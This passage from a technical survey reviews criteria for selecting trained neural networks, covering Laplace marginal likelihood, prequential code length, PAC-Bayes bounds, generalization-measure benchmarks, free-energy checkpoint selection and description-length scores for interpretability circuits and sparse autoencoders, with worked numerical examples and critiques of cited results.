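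### Laplace's method for a whole network

In 1992 MacKay proposed applying Laplace's method to a trained network and keeping the terms that BIC drops. Immer, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning*, adapted this to modern networks. With a Gaussian prior of precision α on every weight, the estimate is

$$F \approx nL_n(w^*) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert w^*\rVert^2 + \frac12\sum_{j=1}^{d}\log\left(1+\frac{\mu_j}{\alpha}\right),$$

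where w\* minimizes the first two terms together and the μ_j are the eigenvalues of the curvature of the total training loss. A flat direction has μ_j = 0 and adds nothing, whereas BIC adds ½ log n for it. The prior keeps the determinant positive, so the formula gives a finite answer even for a singular model.

Most networks are too large for the full Hessian, so Immer and colleagues replace it with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which requires only first derivatives of the outputs, and then simplify that further. Their Kronecker approximation treats each layer separately and represents it with two small matrices. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, these have a million entries each, whereas a single full matrix would have a trillion. The version that needs the least computation keeps only a diagonal of squared gradients. During training, the method alternates between updating the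 weights and adjusting each layer's α to raise the estimated marginal likelihood.

Singularity still causes errors, because Laplace's method assumes a single quadratic peak. Consider y = abx + noise, the small-weight form of the one-unit tanh network, with a true output of zero, a million observations and standard normal priors on a and b. Suppose fitting the noise raises the log-likelihood by 0.5, the average gain. The exact free energy is then 5.0 higher than that of a model that always outputs zero. Laplace's method estimates this difference as 3.5, and BIC estimates it as 13.3. Laplace's method is much closer than BIC, but it penalizes the surplus unit too little, because its penalty grows like ¼ log n and the correct coefficient, λ, is ½.

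The simplified matrices have the opposite effect. ReLU rescaling involves weights in two neighboring layers, and both approximations drop the terms that link layers. Suppose a unit has one incoming and one outgoing weight, both equal to 1, α is 1, and the data give each weight a curvature of 10,000 on its own. The full matrix has one eigenvalue of 20,000 and one of zero, so the penalty is 4.95. Dropping the terms that link the weights makes both directions seem constrained and raises the penalty to 9.21.

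In the experiments, the ranking of the networks was more stable than the values. On the CIFAR-10 images, a plain convolutional network had an estimated log marginal likelihood of −0.97 per image with the Kronecker version and −1.36 with the diagonal one. A ResNet had −0.72 and −0.88. The ResNet ranked higher with both versions, but over 50,000 images the plain network's two values differ by almost 20,000. Each version also learned its own values of α. In a larger comparison of about 40 networks per data set, the rank correlation between the diagonal estimate and test accuracy was 0.97 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 0.69 on FashionMNIST, a collection of clothing images.

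### A good prior and a good forecast

Even an exact marginal likelihood may be the wrong score for choosing a trained network. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, point out that it measures how well the prior predicts the training data, while users usually want to know how well the posterior predicts new data. The difference is visible when we write the marginal likelihood as a chain of forecasts:

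$$\log Z_n = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

The last terms resemble a test on new data, but the first terms, which count just as much, are forecasts from almost no data. Fong and Holmes make the same point in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, where they prove that the log marginal likelihood is equivalent to cross-validation averaged over every test-set size, including the full dataset, which leaves nothing to train on.

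A small version of one of Lotfi and colleagues' examples shows the consequence. The data are ten observations from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the first five and the last five each happen to average zero. One model has a very wide prior on the mean, and the other has a narrow prior centered away from 0. The table gives log likelihoods relative to those of the best-fitting mean.

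| | Prior mean 0, variance 10,000 | Prior mean 1, variance 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Log marginal likelihood | −5.76 | −2.85 |
| Estimated mean after ten observations | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Excess loss on a new observation | 0.002 | 0.120 |
| Log likelihood of the last five, given the first five | −0.35 | −0.98 |

The marginal likelihood favors the narrow prior by 18 to 1, although the narrow prior's forecasts are much worse. Most of the wide prior's deficit comes from the first observation, which it could hardly predict, but it learns quickly after that. Lotfi and colleagues use this kind of case to dispute Clare Lyle and colleagues' claim that models that train faster have a higher marginal likelihood.

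The same thing can happen when one model has too few parameters. Lotfi and colleagues generated 100 points from a sum of waves with nine frequencies and compared a nine-frequency model with one limited to three. The smaller model had the higher log marginal likelihood, 53.8 to 28.9. Its marginal likelihood stayed higher until there were 297 points, although the larger model gave better forecasts from about 50 points on. The larger model's prior gave all nine waves the same expected strength, but the faster ones were weaker. Correcting the prior removed the larger model's disadvantage.

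Their remedy is the conditional marginal likelihood, which scores only the later observations, given the earlier ones. In the last row of the table, it favors the wide prior by almost 2 to 1. In the wave example, Lotfi and colleagues condition on 85 points and report 11.45 for the small model and 28.9 for the large one. The 28.9 repeats the large model's ordinary score and must be a mistake, because with this much noise even perfect forecasts of the other 15 points would score only about 13 on average.

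To apply the conditional score to networks, they train on 80% of the data, use 5% to adjust the width of the Laplace posterior, and score the remaining 15%. They acknowledge that this is close to an ordinary hold-out test. It therefore loses the main practical attraction of the marginal likelihood, needing no held-out data.

Lotfi and colleagues also repeated Immer and colleagues' comparison with 25 architectures. With a fixed α of 100, the Laplace estimate correlated positively with test accuracy. As they lowered α to 0.1 and then to 0.001, the correlation became increasingly negative, although test accuracy hardly changed. Tuning α for each layer, as Immer and colleagues do, made the correlation positive again. With a single tuned α for the whole network, it stayed negative among the plain convolutional networks. The high correlations Immer and colleagues found therefore depend on how flexible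 the prior is, and analysts have no theory for choosing that flexibility.

### Prequential coding

Description length uses the result from information theory that a label with predicted probability p takes −log₂ p bits to transmit. A network's log loss in bits is therefore the length of a message containing the labels, but the receiver also needs the network. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) notes that sending each weight of a good CIFAR-10 network as a 32-bit number would take more than 428 million bits, whereas sending the 50,000 labels without a network takes 166,000 bits.

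Prequential coding avoids sending the weights. The sender and receiver share the inputs, architecture, starting weights and training procedure, including its random seed, but only the sender has the labels.

1. The sender transmits a first block of labels, treating all classes as equally likely.
2. Both sides train the same network on that block.
3. The sender encodes the next block with the network's predictions, at a cost equal to its log loss on that block.
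4. The receiver decodes the block, both sides retrain on all the labels so far, and they repeat the last two steps until no labels remain.

Suppose there are 1,600 examples with four classes, so each label costs 2 bits without a network. The table compares two invented networks.

| Labels sent | Trained on | Small network: bits per label | Small network: total so far | Large network: bits per label | Large network: total so far |
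|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0 | 2.00 | 200 | 2.00 | 200 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 1.20 | 320 | 2.50 | 450 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.90 | 500 | 1.30 | 710 |
| 401–800 | 400 | 0.80 | 820 | 0.60 | 950 |
| 801–1,600 | 800 | 0.75 | 1,420 | 0.30 | 1,190 |

Both networks shorten the message to well below 3,200 bits, and the large network's message is 230 bits shorter than the small one's. The large network's extra weights add length only indirectly, in the early blocks, where it overfits and predicts worse than guessing.

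This calculation doesn't require identifiable parameters because it uses only predictions on labels the network has not yet seen. Two weight settings that make the same predictions give the same code length, and the calculation doesn't use the parameter count, the Fisher matrix or the shape of the posterior. If the model is identifiable and contains the true distribution, and some further conditions hold, the code length still grows by (d/2) log₂ n, as in BIC. Blier and Ollivier note that deep networks usually satisfy none of those conditions.

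On MNIST, the best prequential code tested needed 4,100 bits for 60,000 labels, compared with 199,000 without a network. On CIFAR-10, the best needed 45,300. Codes that transmit a Gaussian approximation to the posterior were much longer, at 22,200 bits on MNIST and 89,000 on CIFAR-10. Memorizing labels doesn't shorten a prequential code, because a network trained on random labels cannot predict the next block. By a counting argument, any given code has less than a one in a thousand chance of saving more than 11 bits on random labels.

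If the forecasts came from the full Bayesian posterior instead of one trained network, the prequential code length would be exactly the free energy, in bits. Lotfi and colleagues' objection therefore applies here too. At 800 examples in the table, the small network has the shorter total code length, although the large one already predicts better. Blier and Ollivier saw the same delay on CIFAR-10, where one network beat guessing after 1,000 images but needed 5,000 to make up for its early losses. Switching between models partway through the message shortens this delay. The code length also measures a training procedure rather than one set of weights, so it can't be used to score a finished network whose training nobody can repeat.

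In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) subtract the final network's training loss from the prequential code length. They call the difference the regret and interpret it as the network's description length. Across 540 ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, the regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between test and training loss. Some correlation is expected, because each block's loss is a test loss measured before training on that block, so the regret is roughly a sum of such gaps over the course of training.

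The theoretical guarantee does not explain the correlation, because the proof includes the length of a description of which examples were in the training set. That length is so large that the resulting bound does not rule out the network misclassifying every test example, however small the network's regret is.

### Compressibility and the learning coefficient

A message can also begin with the weights, rounded to take fewer bits. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) prove in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* that there is a code of this kind whose length depends on the learning coefficient λ. The code gives shorter descriptions to distributions that a larger volume of parameter settings can approximate. With n observations, the description only needs to be accurate to within an error of about 1/n, and the volume of settings that close to the truth shrinks like n^(−λ). The code is therefore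 longer than the ideal code by a bounded term plus λ log n − (m−1) log log n, which is the penalty in Watanabe's free energy formula. The proof assumes independent observations and a model that can represent the truth.

A less formal argument links this to practical compression. If we allow rounding the weights to raise the loss by up to ε, each weight needs about (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits, so networks with a larger λ should be harder to compress.

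Urdshals and colleagues tested this on Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using checkpoints from training steps 2,000 to 90,000. For each checkpoint, they estimated the LLC and measured how much compression it took to raise the loss by 0.5.

| Compression method | Relation to the estimated LLC |
|---|---|
| Rounding weights to a grid | The number of grid values needed rose linearly with the LLC (R² of 0.98 or more) over selected ranges of checkpoints |
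| Replacing weight matrices with low-rank products | The share of parameters needed mostly rose, but leveled off late in training for the largest model |
| Adding noise in proportion to each weight | The amount of noise tolerated mostly fell |
| Adding equal noise to all weights | No simple pattern |
| Removing attention heads, then retraining | Results too irregular to compare |

The linear fits may reflect little more than training time. In most of these models the LLC rises smoothly during training, and Urdshals and colleagues report similar curves when they plot compressibility against the training step. The fits also leave out some checkpoints, and they use the number of grid values, whereas the argument predicts that the logarithm of that number should be linear in the LLC.

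The magnitudes do not match. The estimated LLCs are in the hundreds, so the formula gives less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per weight for every model, while rounding each weight to one of just two values takes one bit. One reason is that the formula compares only the volumes of a grid cell and the low-loss region. The region is long in some directions and very thin in others, so a cube of the same volume does not fit inside it. A loss increase of 0.5 is also much larger than the small ε the theory assumes. The results support a rough ordering of checkpoints within one training run, but they don't confirm the LLC estimates as bit counts.

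### PAC-Bayes bounds

Both the marginal likelihood and description length balance fit against the amount of information in the weights. PAC-Bayes bounds turn a similar balance into a guarantee. Before seeing the data, the analyst fixes a prior φ over weights, a requirement that the PAC-Bayes version of the IIC did not meet. After training, the analyst chooses any distribution ρ over weights, which need not be the Bayesian posterior. For an error measure between 0 and 1, an early bound by David McAllester, which Lotfi and colleagues discuss, states that with probability at least 1 − δ,

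$$\text{true error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\varphi)+\log(n/\delta)+2}{2n-1}}.$$

Both errors are averages over weights drawn from ρ, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If ρ puts all its probability on a single network that takes B bits to describe, the divergence is B log 2 and the bound becomes a compression bound. The bound does not involve the Fisher matrix, so it holds for singular models.

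The bound is hard to make small enough to be useful. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the square-root term exceeds 23 for a network with ten million 8-bit weights, which is too large to constrain an error rate that cannot exceed 1. Reducing that term to 0.2 requires describing the network in about 5,700 bits. Researchers call a bound non-vacuous if it is lower than the error rate of random guessing. Dziugaite and Roy obtained one for a small MNIST network in 2017 by searching for a distribution ρ that minimized the bound.

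Researchers have since found non-vacuous bounds for language models, mostly by compressing them. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that one such bound for LLaMA2 applies to versions of the model with weights rounded to 2 bits and may not hold for the original. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) instead bases its complexity term on a dictionary of the model's internal features. For GPT-2 Small, the bound is 14.84 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for uniform guessing and a measured loss of 7.37. For Gemma-2B, the bound is 13.60, compared with 17.97 for guessing and a measured loss of 6.43. With 32,000 calibration samples instead of 200,000, the GPT-2 bound rises to 20.11 and becomes vacuous. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) applies PAC-Bayes to the choice of a prompt, which takes far less information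 to describe than billions of weights.

The model with the tighter bound is not always the better one. Suppose two networks are trained on the same 50,000 examples. The first has a training error of 5% and a divergence of 5,000, which gives a bound of 27%. The second has a training error of 10% and a divergence of 500, which gives a bound of 17%. Their true errors could easily be 6% and 11%. Both bounds would hold, but choosing the network with the smaller bound would select the one with the higher true error.

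Lotfi and colleagues argue that this happens regularly in deep learning. Pruning, rounding and restricting the weights tighten a bound but usually make predictions worse, while adding parameters usually improves predictions and loosens the bound. They cite Maddox and colleagues' finding that bounds can correlate negatively with performance across architectures.

Pascal Germain and colleagues showed that when the log loss is bounded, a higher marginal likelihood gives a tighter PAC-Bayes bound. The guarantee holds only for a prior fixed in advance, which limits its support for choosing models by marginal likelihood. Comparing k fixed models adds only log k to the divergence term in the bound, which is negligible when k is small. Tuning a continuous prior parameter on the training data, as Immer and colleagues do with α, removes the guarantee.

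### Training runs and curvature computations

Each Laplace estimate needs a full pass over the training data, because the log determinant can't be computed from small batches. Immer and colleagues' method took about twice as long as ordinary training when it computed the Kronecker version every ten epochs while tuning up to about 400 prior settings. Lotfi and colleagues' conditional score needs a separate training run on part of the data, plus a Laplace approximation or posterior samples.

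Prequential coding needs no curvature, but an exact version would retrain the network after every label. Retraining only after each block of labels makes it practical. If each block doubles the amount of data and training time is proportional to the number of examples, all the intermediate runs together take about as long as one full run. Finer blocks take longer. Training from scratch at 40 stages that grow by a constant factor from 100 to 50,000 examples would take almost as long as seven full runs. Yang and colleagues used 40 blocks and saved time by starting each stage from the previous weights.

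Language models often see each batch only once, so the loss recorded just before each update already gives the prequential code length for that batch. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses the area between this loss curve and the final loss as a rough description length, which takes almost no extra compute if the training log is available. Estimating the LLC takes more compute. Urdshals and colleagues needed about three and a half hours on an H200 GPU for each Pythia-6.9B checkpoint.

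A PAC-Bayes bound takes little computation to evaluate once ρ and the prior are fixed, since it requires only the training error and the divergence. Most of the computation goes into finding a version of the network simple enough to give a useful bound, for example by optimizing a distribution over weights, or by compressing the network and retraining it. The guarantee then covers that version instead of the original.

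## How well these criteria rank trained networks

A criterion can help someone choose a network even if its derivation fails, as long as it ranks trained networks correctly. To test this, researchers train many networks with different settings, such as learning rate and width, and use the criterion to score each one from its training data. They then measure every network on test data and compare the two rankings. Many of these studies try to predict the generalization gap, which is training accuracy minus test accuracy, rather than test accuracy.

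### Three ways to grade a ranking

Suppose two criteria rank the same five networks, with rank 1 for the network each criterion prefers.

| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap | Rank by criterion 1 | Rank by criterion 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 91% | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 85% | 80% | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 100% | 90% | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 100% | 88% | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| E | 100% | 85% | 15 | 5 | 2 |

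Kendall's rank correlation is the number of pairs in the correct order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Five networks form ten pairs. Criterion 1 reverses only A and B, so its correlation is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Criterion 2 ranks B correctly against the other four networks but reverses the remaining six pairs, so its correlation is (4 − 6)/10 = −0.2.

Sign error is the share of pairs in the wrong order, with a tie counting as half an error. It is 0.1 for criterion 1 and 0.6 for criterion 2.

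Normalized regret depends only on the network that the criterion selects:

$$\text{normalized regret} = \frac{\text{gap of the selected network} - \text{smallest gap}}{\text{largest gap} - \text{smallest gap}}.$$

Regret is 0 for the best possible choice and 1 for the worst. Criterion 1 selects A and has a regret of (8 − 5)/(15 − 5) = 0.3. Criterion 2 selects B and has a regret of 0, despite its much lower correlation. Choosing at random would give an average regret of 0.5.

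B is also the least accurate of the five networks on test data. Its gap is small only because it fits the training data badly, and a network that guessed at random would have a gap of about zero.

### Averages that hide failures

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues ran the first large test of this kind. They trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers (SVHN), varying the batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and optimizer. They then scored the networks with 40 measures.

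They found that a measure can have a high overall correlation with the gap for a trivial reason, such as tracking only depth. In their networks, a measure that recorded depth perfectly and was otherwise random would have a Kendall correlation of 0.362 with the gap, although it could not distinguish two networks of equal depth. They therefore also computed the correlation within small groups of networks that differ in only one setting, then averaged over the groups and the seven settings. This controlled correlation is 0.11 for the depth measure, about what we would expect if its correlation were 0.77 when depth varies and zero when any of the other six settings varies.

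The best measures overall, including some PAC-Bayes bounds, were based on sharpness, which is how much perturbing the weights raises the loss. Many measures based on the size of the weights did badly, and some correlated negatively with the generalization gap.

Even a controlled average can hide failures. A measure with a sign error of 0.1 in nine comparisons and 0.9 in a tenth has an average error of only 0.18, but it reverses almost every pair in the tenth. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) grades each measure by its worst sign error over many such comparisons. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, no measure was reliable in every comparison. Some had low errors in 90% of the comparisons, especially on SVHN alone, so an average would have made them look dependable.

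### A benchmark that includes AIC, WAIC and Takeuchi's criterion

In 2026, Nakai and colleagues added information criteria to this kind of test and used test images that were altered in ways the training images were not. They trained about 13,000 networks of three types on CIFAR-10: a three-layer convolutional network, a 32-layer ResNet, and Network in Network (NiN), another convolutional design. Each network trained on 80% of the training images, with the rest kept for validation. The test images came from CIFAR-10-C, which contains corrupted versions of the originals, and CIFAR-10-P, which turns each image into a sequence of slightly perturbed copies.

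The selection test used 26 candidate sets of networks, 13 for each kind of test image. The networks in a set had the same architecture and came from the same series of training runs. Each measure selected one network from every set without using any altered images. Regret is the gap between training accuracy and accuracy on the altered images.

Nakai and colleagues scored only the penalty terms of the three criteria, which makes sense when the target is a gap. They computed Takeuchi's penalty using only the diagonals of the two matrices. For WAIC's penalty, they imitated posterior samples by randomly switching off units or adding noise to the weights. The results therefore don't show how well the complete criteria would rank networks.

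The table's first three columns of numbers show controlled correlations with the gap on unaltered, corrupted and perturbed images. The main regret column covers networks with a training log loss of at most 0.01, and the last column covers all networks.

| Selected by | Unaltered | Corrupted | Perturbed | Main regret | Regret, all networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best sharpness measure | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.132 | 0.071 |
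| Takeuchi penalty | −0.01 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.175 | 0.144 |
| Validation accuracy | – | – | – | 0.178 | 0.300 |
| Training loss | −0.10 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.195 | 0.292 |
| WAIC penalty | −0.08 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.200 | 0.189 |
| AIC penalty | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.07 | 0.351 | 0.398 |
| Random choice | – | – | – | 0.394 | 0.478 |
| Validation loss | – | – | – | 0.435 | 0.370 |

The information criteria had a mean regret of 0.242 as a family, but this average combines two fairly useful penalties with one that is nearly useless. All the simple networks have the same number of parameters, and so do all the ResNets, so AIC's penalty cannot distinguish them, and the complete AIC would rank them by training loss alone. The NiN networks varied in width and depth, and among them a larger AIC penalty tended to go with a smaller gap, with controlled correlations of −0.18 on corrupted images and −0.21 on perturbed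 ones. The family's mean regret was also lower on the simple networks (0.173) than on the ResNets (0.332), where random choice had 0.364.

The best sharpness measure multiplies the rise in loss under random weight noise by how far the weights have moved since training began. Its advantage over validation accuracy is uncertain. The 95% intervals for regret overlap, at 0.084 to 0.188 for the sharpness measure and 0.111 to 0.255 for validation accuracy, and they don't account for the networks that the candidate sets share. Each method selected a network from the best fifth of the set in 58% of cases. The sharpness measure is also the best of 40 measures only in hindsight. The twelve measures in its family had a mean regret of 0.291, so an analyst who had picked one of them in advance could easily have done worse than with validation accuracy.

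PAC-Bayes bounds did much worse here than in Jiang and colleagues' study. Three of the four versions had higher regret than random choice. One of them gave exactly the same results as the size of the weights, which suggests that its other terms had no effect on the ranking.

On unaltered images, all three penalties had correlations close to zero or slightly negative, even though the theory behind them is about new data from the same source. Takeuchi's penalty had a correlation of 0.32 among networks that differed in learning rate and −0.23 among those that differed in weight decay, and these partly offset each other in the average.

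One reason may be that the penalties estimate a gap in log loss, while the study measured a gap in accuracy. An accurate network can still have a high log loss if it is overconfident in its few mistakes. Selecting by validation loss, which measures log loss on new data directly, gave a main regret of 0.435, worse than random choice. So even a perfect estimate of that loss would have been a poor guide to the accuracy gap on altered images. The high correlations that Naganuma and colleagues found were between a version of Takeuchi's criterion and a gap in loss.

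### How the threshold changes the result

Nakai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not set the 0.01 threshold in advance, and that training loss is one of the measures under test. They also caution that a small gap is not the same as high accuracy, but the distinction matters much less among networks that meet the threshold. A misclassified image has a log loss of at least log 2, or 0.69, so a network with an average loss of 0.01 can misclassify at most 1.4% of its training images. All the networks in the main analysis therefore have almost the same training accuracy, and the one with the smallest gap must have the highest accuracy on the altered images, or very close to it.

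Removing the threshold adds about 3,300 networks, including some that fit their training data poorly. The regret of validation accuracy then rises from 0.178 to 0.300, while that of the best sharpness measure falls to 0.071. This is probably because some of the added networks, like network B in the example, have a small gap and low accuracy. Selecting by validation accuracy avoids such networks, which raises the regret but is right for anyone who wants an accurate network. The main analysis is more useful for that purpose, and in it Takeuchi's penalty and validation accuracy are practically tied.

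Validation accuracy was less helpful when the corruption was stronger. Its regret rose from 0.129 at the mildest of five levels to 0.365 at the most severe, although the regret of random choice also rose, from 0.335 to 0.508. Each level had only four or five candidate sets. The best measures also changed, and none of the top five at the mildest level were in the top five at the next.

### Choosing pretraining checkpoints by free energy

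The benchmark did not include any estimate of free energy. Munn and Wei (2025) tested one on a different problem in *A Bayesian Model Selection Criterion for Selecting Pretraining Checkpoints*. Developers often pretrain a network on a large data set and later fine-tune it for a task with much less data. They may have to choose which checkpoint (a saved copy of the network) to fine-tune before they know the task.

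Munn and Wei score a checkpoint by the WBIC of its neighborhood, which they estimate with SGLD. They expect a checkpoint surrounded by many good parameter settings for the pretraining data to also have many good settings nearby for a related task.

The experiment used 85 ResNet-18 checkpoints, pretrained on 64 classes of small photographs with 17 combinations of learning rate, batch size and momentum and five random seeds per combination. Each checkpoint was then fine-tuned for 100 steps on classes it had never seen. One test used all 20 new classes with 480 training images each, and the other averaged over 100 small tasks with five classes and five training images per class. The table gives Pearson correlations between each criterion's score and accuracy after fine-tuning. Negative values are desirable because lower scores should go with higher accuracy.

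| Score on the pretraining data | 20 classes, many images | 5 classes, 5 images each |
|---|---|---|
| Free energy (local WBIC) | −0.82 | −0.89 |
| Geometric complexity | −0.77 | −0.44 |
| Neural collapse | −0.63 | −0.19 |

Geometric complexity measures how sharply a network's output varies with its input, and neural collapse measures how tightly the network groups images of the same class. Free energy was only slightly better than geometric complexity when the new task had plenty of data, but much better when it had only 25 images. Training loss was of little use for this choice because it often converged to nearly the same value in every run. A second set of experiments, with a different architecture and data set, showed the same pattern.

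To justify the score, Munn and Wei prove an upper bound on the free energy for the new task. The bound depends on M, the largest factor by which any labeled example is more common in the new task than in the pretraining data. By this argument, a checkpoint b with a higher pretraining loss K but a lower learning coefficient λ is preferable to a checkpoint a when

$$\frac{m}{\log m} < \frac{1}{M}\cdot\frac{\lambda_a-\lambda_b}{K_b-K_a},$$

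where m is the number of examples for the new task. If M is 10, the losses differ by 0.01 and the coefficients by 100, the simpler checkpoint b is preferable up to about 9,100 examples. With more data than that, the difference in loss matters more.

However, the bound does not explain the experiment. Munn and Wei note that M is infinite if the new task has labels absent from pretraining, and all 20 of their test classes were new. The proof also assumes that λ is no larger for the new task than for pretraining. The link they draw between free energy and accuracy applies only to predictions averaged over a posterior, but they fine-tuned single networks.

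The correlations could be confounded, a problem that Jiang and colleagues had warned about. Munn and Wei varied only learning rate, batch size and momentum, one at a time, and chose them because earlier work had shown that they change the free energy. A higher learning rate could lower the free energy and separately improve fine-tuning. A correlation among checkpoints with the same values for all three settings would test this, but Munn and Wei do not report one.

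Munn and Wei also don't compare free energy with accuracy on held-out pretraining images, or with simply fine-tuning every checkpoint on a similar task with known labels. They acknowledge that computing the score for models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters remains an open problem.

### When a criterion beats held-out data

These studies give no reason to replace held-out testing when there are plenty of labeled examples like those the network will encounter. With 10,000 validation images, an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. Reusing the same images for many comparisons makes the winner look slightly better than it is. If 1,000 equally good networks had independent errors of this size, the highest score would be about one percentage point too high.

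Held-out testing is much weaker when labels are scarce. In Munn and Wei's small tasks, setting aside five of the 25 images would leave only 20 for fine-tuning, and the resulting accuracy estimate would have a standard error of about 18 percentage points at 80% accuracy. A score that uses only pretraining data avoids both problems, as do WAIC and the marginal likelihood for small statistical models.

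A criterion can also help when the target task has no labels, as with the altered images in Nakai and colleagues' benchmark. Validation accuracy on the original images was competitive there, so a criterion is most useful when the new data differ greatly from the old. One can also estimate accuracy from a network's confidence on unlabeled new data. Nakai and colleagues did not include this method, so it is unclear whether the penalties would do better than it.

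The third case is a test set that has leaked into the training data. The test loss then has the same optimistic bias as the training loss, and a network that memorizes more will look better. A criterion that corrects the training loss with a penalty doesn't need an untouched test set, so in principle it can still compare the networks. But its derivation usually assumes independent observations, and repeated examples in the training data violate that assumption. Neither benchmark tested this case. If someone can collect and label new examples after training, testing on those is more direct.

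## Scoring interpretability hypotheses by fit and description length

Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out how a trained network computes its outputs, so the candidates are different explanations of one network instead of different networks. Researchers may propose different circuits for the same behavior, different dictionaries of features for the same layer, or different algorithms for the whole computation. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes a case in which two teams explained what appeared to be the same model with algorithms that cannot both be right.

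Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest looking for explanations that are at a local maximum of

$$\log P(\text{data}\mid E) - k(E),$$

where E is the explanation and k(E) is its complexity. This has the same form as BIC, a log-likelihood minus a penalty. They list three ways to measure complexity: counting the parts of the explanation, counting the bits needed to state it, and finding the shortest program that generates it. These can rank explanations differently, and they consider the right choice an open question. There is still no standard score. A survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, proposes a common framework for evaluating interpretability claims and lists evaluation among the field's open problems.

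### Circuits and the cost of an edge

Researchers measure a circuit's faithfulness by switching off the rest of the network and comparing the output with the full network's. Adding a connection, or edge, can make a circuit less faithful, because some components partly cancel others. But raising the limit on the number of edges never makes the best available circuit less faithful, and the whole network is perfectly faithful. Selecting by faithfulness alone therefore leads to the whole network, just as selecting by fit alone leads to the largest regression.

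Two other common criteria are completeness and minimality. A circuit C is complete if, for every subset of C, removing that subset from both C and the full network leaves the two behaving alike. It is minimal if each component affects the circuit's behavior once some subset of the other components is removed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that these criteria can conflict with faithfulness and with each other. Checking them exhaustively is also rarely possible. The 26-component bracket circuit in Pythia-1B, for example, has 67 million subsets.

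Automated searches such as ACDC remove an edge if removing it changes the output by less than a threshold. The analyst chooses this threshold, which sets how much fit to give up for a simpler circuit. We could try to derive it from description length instead. Suppose each edge takes 10 bits to describe, and each output sampled from the network takes extra bits to transmit if the receiver has only the circuit's predictions. The table gives the total bits for three invented candidate circuits.

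| Explanation | Extra bits per output | Total for 1,000 outputs | Total for 100,000 | Total for 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 edges | 0.10 | 600 | 10,500 | 1,000,500 |
| 100 edges | 0.05 | 1,050 | 6,000 | 501,000 |
| Whole network, 32,000 edges | 0 | 320,000 | 320,000 | 320,000 |

Each candidate wins at one of the three sample sizes. In ordinary model selection the available data determine n, but here the analyst can run the network on as many prompts as they like. With enough prompts, a criterion with any fixed penalty per edge selects the whole network, and so does BIC, whose penalty per edge grows as log n. A consistent criterion has to do this, because the whole network did generate the data. A criterion that still favors small circuits at large n needs a penalty that grows in proportion to n, which neither AIC nor BIC has.

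AIC includes a penalty because training loss is too optimistic, but this reason applies only weakly to circuits. A search over thousands of edges can still overfit a small set of prompts. By McAllester's PAC-Bayes bound, a circuit that takes 500 bits to describe could have an error rate on new prompts up to 0.42 higher than on the 1,000 prompts used to find it. With 100,000 prompts the margin falls to 0.04, though it is simpler to test the circuit on fresh prompts. The main reason to prefer a small circuit is that people can understand it, and no statistical theory determines how much faithfulness to give up for that.

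### Description length for sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that approximates a model's activations, the numbers passed between its layers, as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Researchers call each vector a feature and hope it represents one concept. They usually compare SAEs by reconstruction error and L₀, the average number of active features.

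L₀ plays the part of d in AIC, but it omits the size of the dictionary. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, replace it with the number of bits needed to transmit the active features. If the dictionary has D features and each active value takes B bits, this is at most about

$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D).$$

The log₂ D term is the number of bits needed to identify each active feature. Ayonrinde and colleagues applied the formula to one layer of GPT-2, with B = 7.

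| Code | Active numbers | Dictionary size | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense activations | 768 | – | 5,376 |
| Published SAE | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| One entry for every possible 128-token text | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | 2,006 |

The reported figure for the last row is 13,993 bits, which apparently comes from multiplying B by log₂ D, although the paper's formula adds them. The corrected figure is still higher than the SAE's. This row is a lookup table, which has the lowest possible L₀ but explains nothing. Its description is long because identifying one entry in such a large dictionary takes 1,999 bits.

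The advantage over the dense code is less certain. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that the SAE loses information; it reproduces only 93% of the variance in the activations. By a standard result in information theory, an ideal code for 768 numbers with that much error needs at most 1,473 bits, and fewer if the variance is concentrated in a few directions. The SAE's figure also drops to about 1,100 bits if the code omits the order of the active features, which carries no information. The saving is therefore far smaller than the comparison of 1,405 bits with 5,376 suggests.

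The penalty on dictionary size is also weak, because it is logarithmic. An SAE that reached the same error with 40 active features instead of 65 would have a shorter code even if its dictionary had 290 million entries. The formula leaves out the bits needed to send the dictionary itself, which Ayonrinde and colleagues justify by noting that their number does not grow with the amount of data. For the GPT-2 SAE, the dictionary takes about as many bits as the codes for 96,000 tokens, so the omission is harmless with many millions of tokens, but it would matter for a dictionary thousands of times larger.

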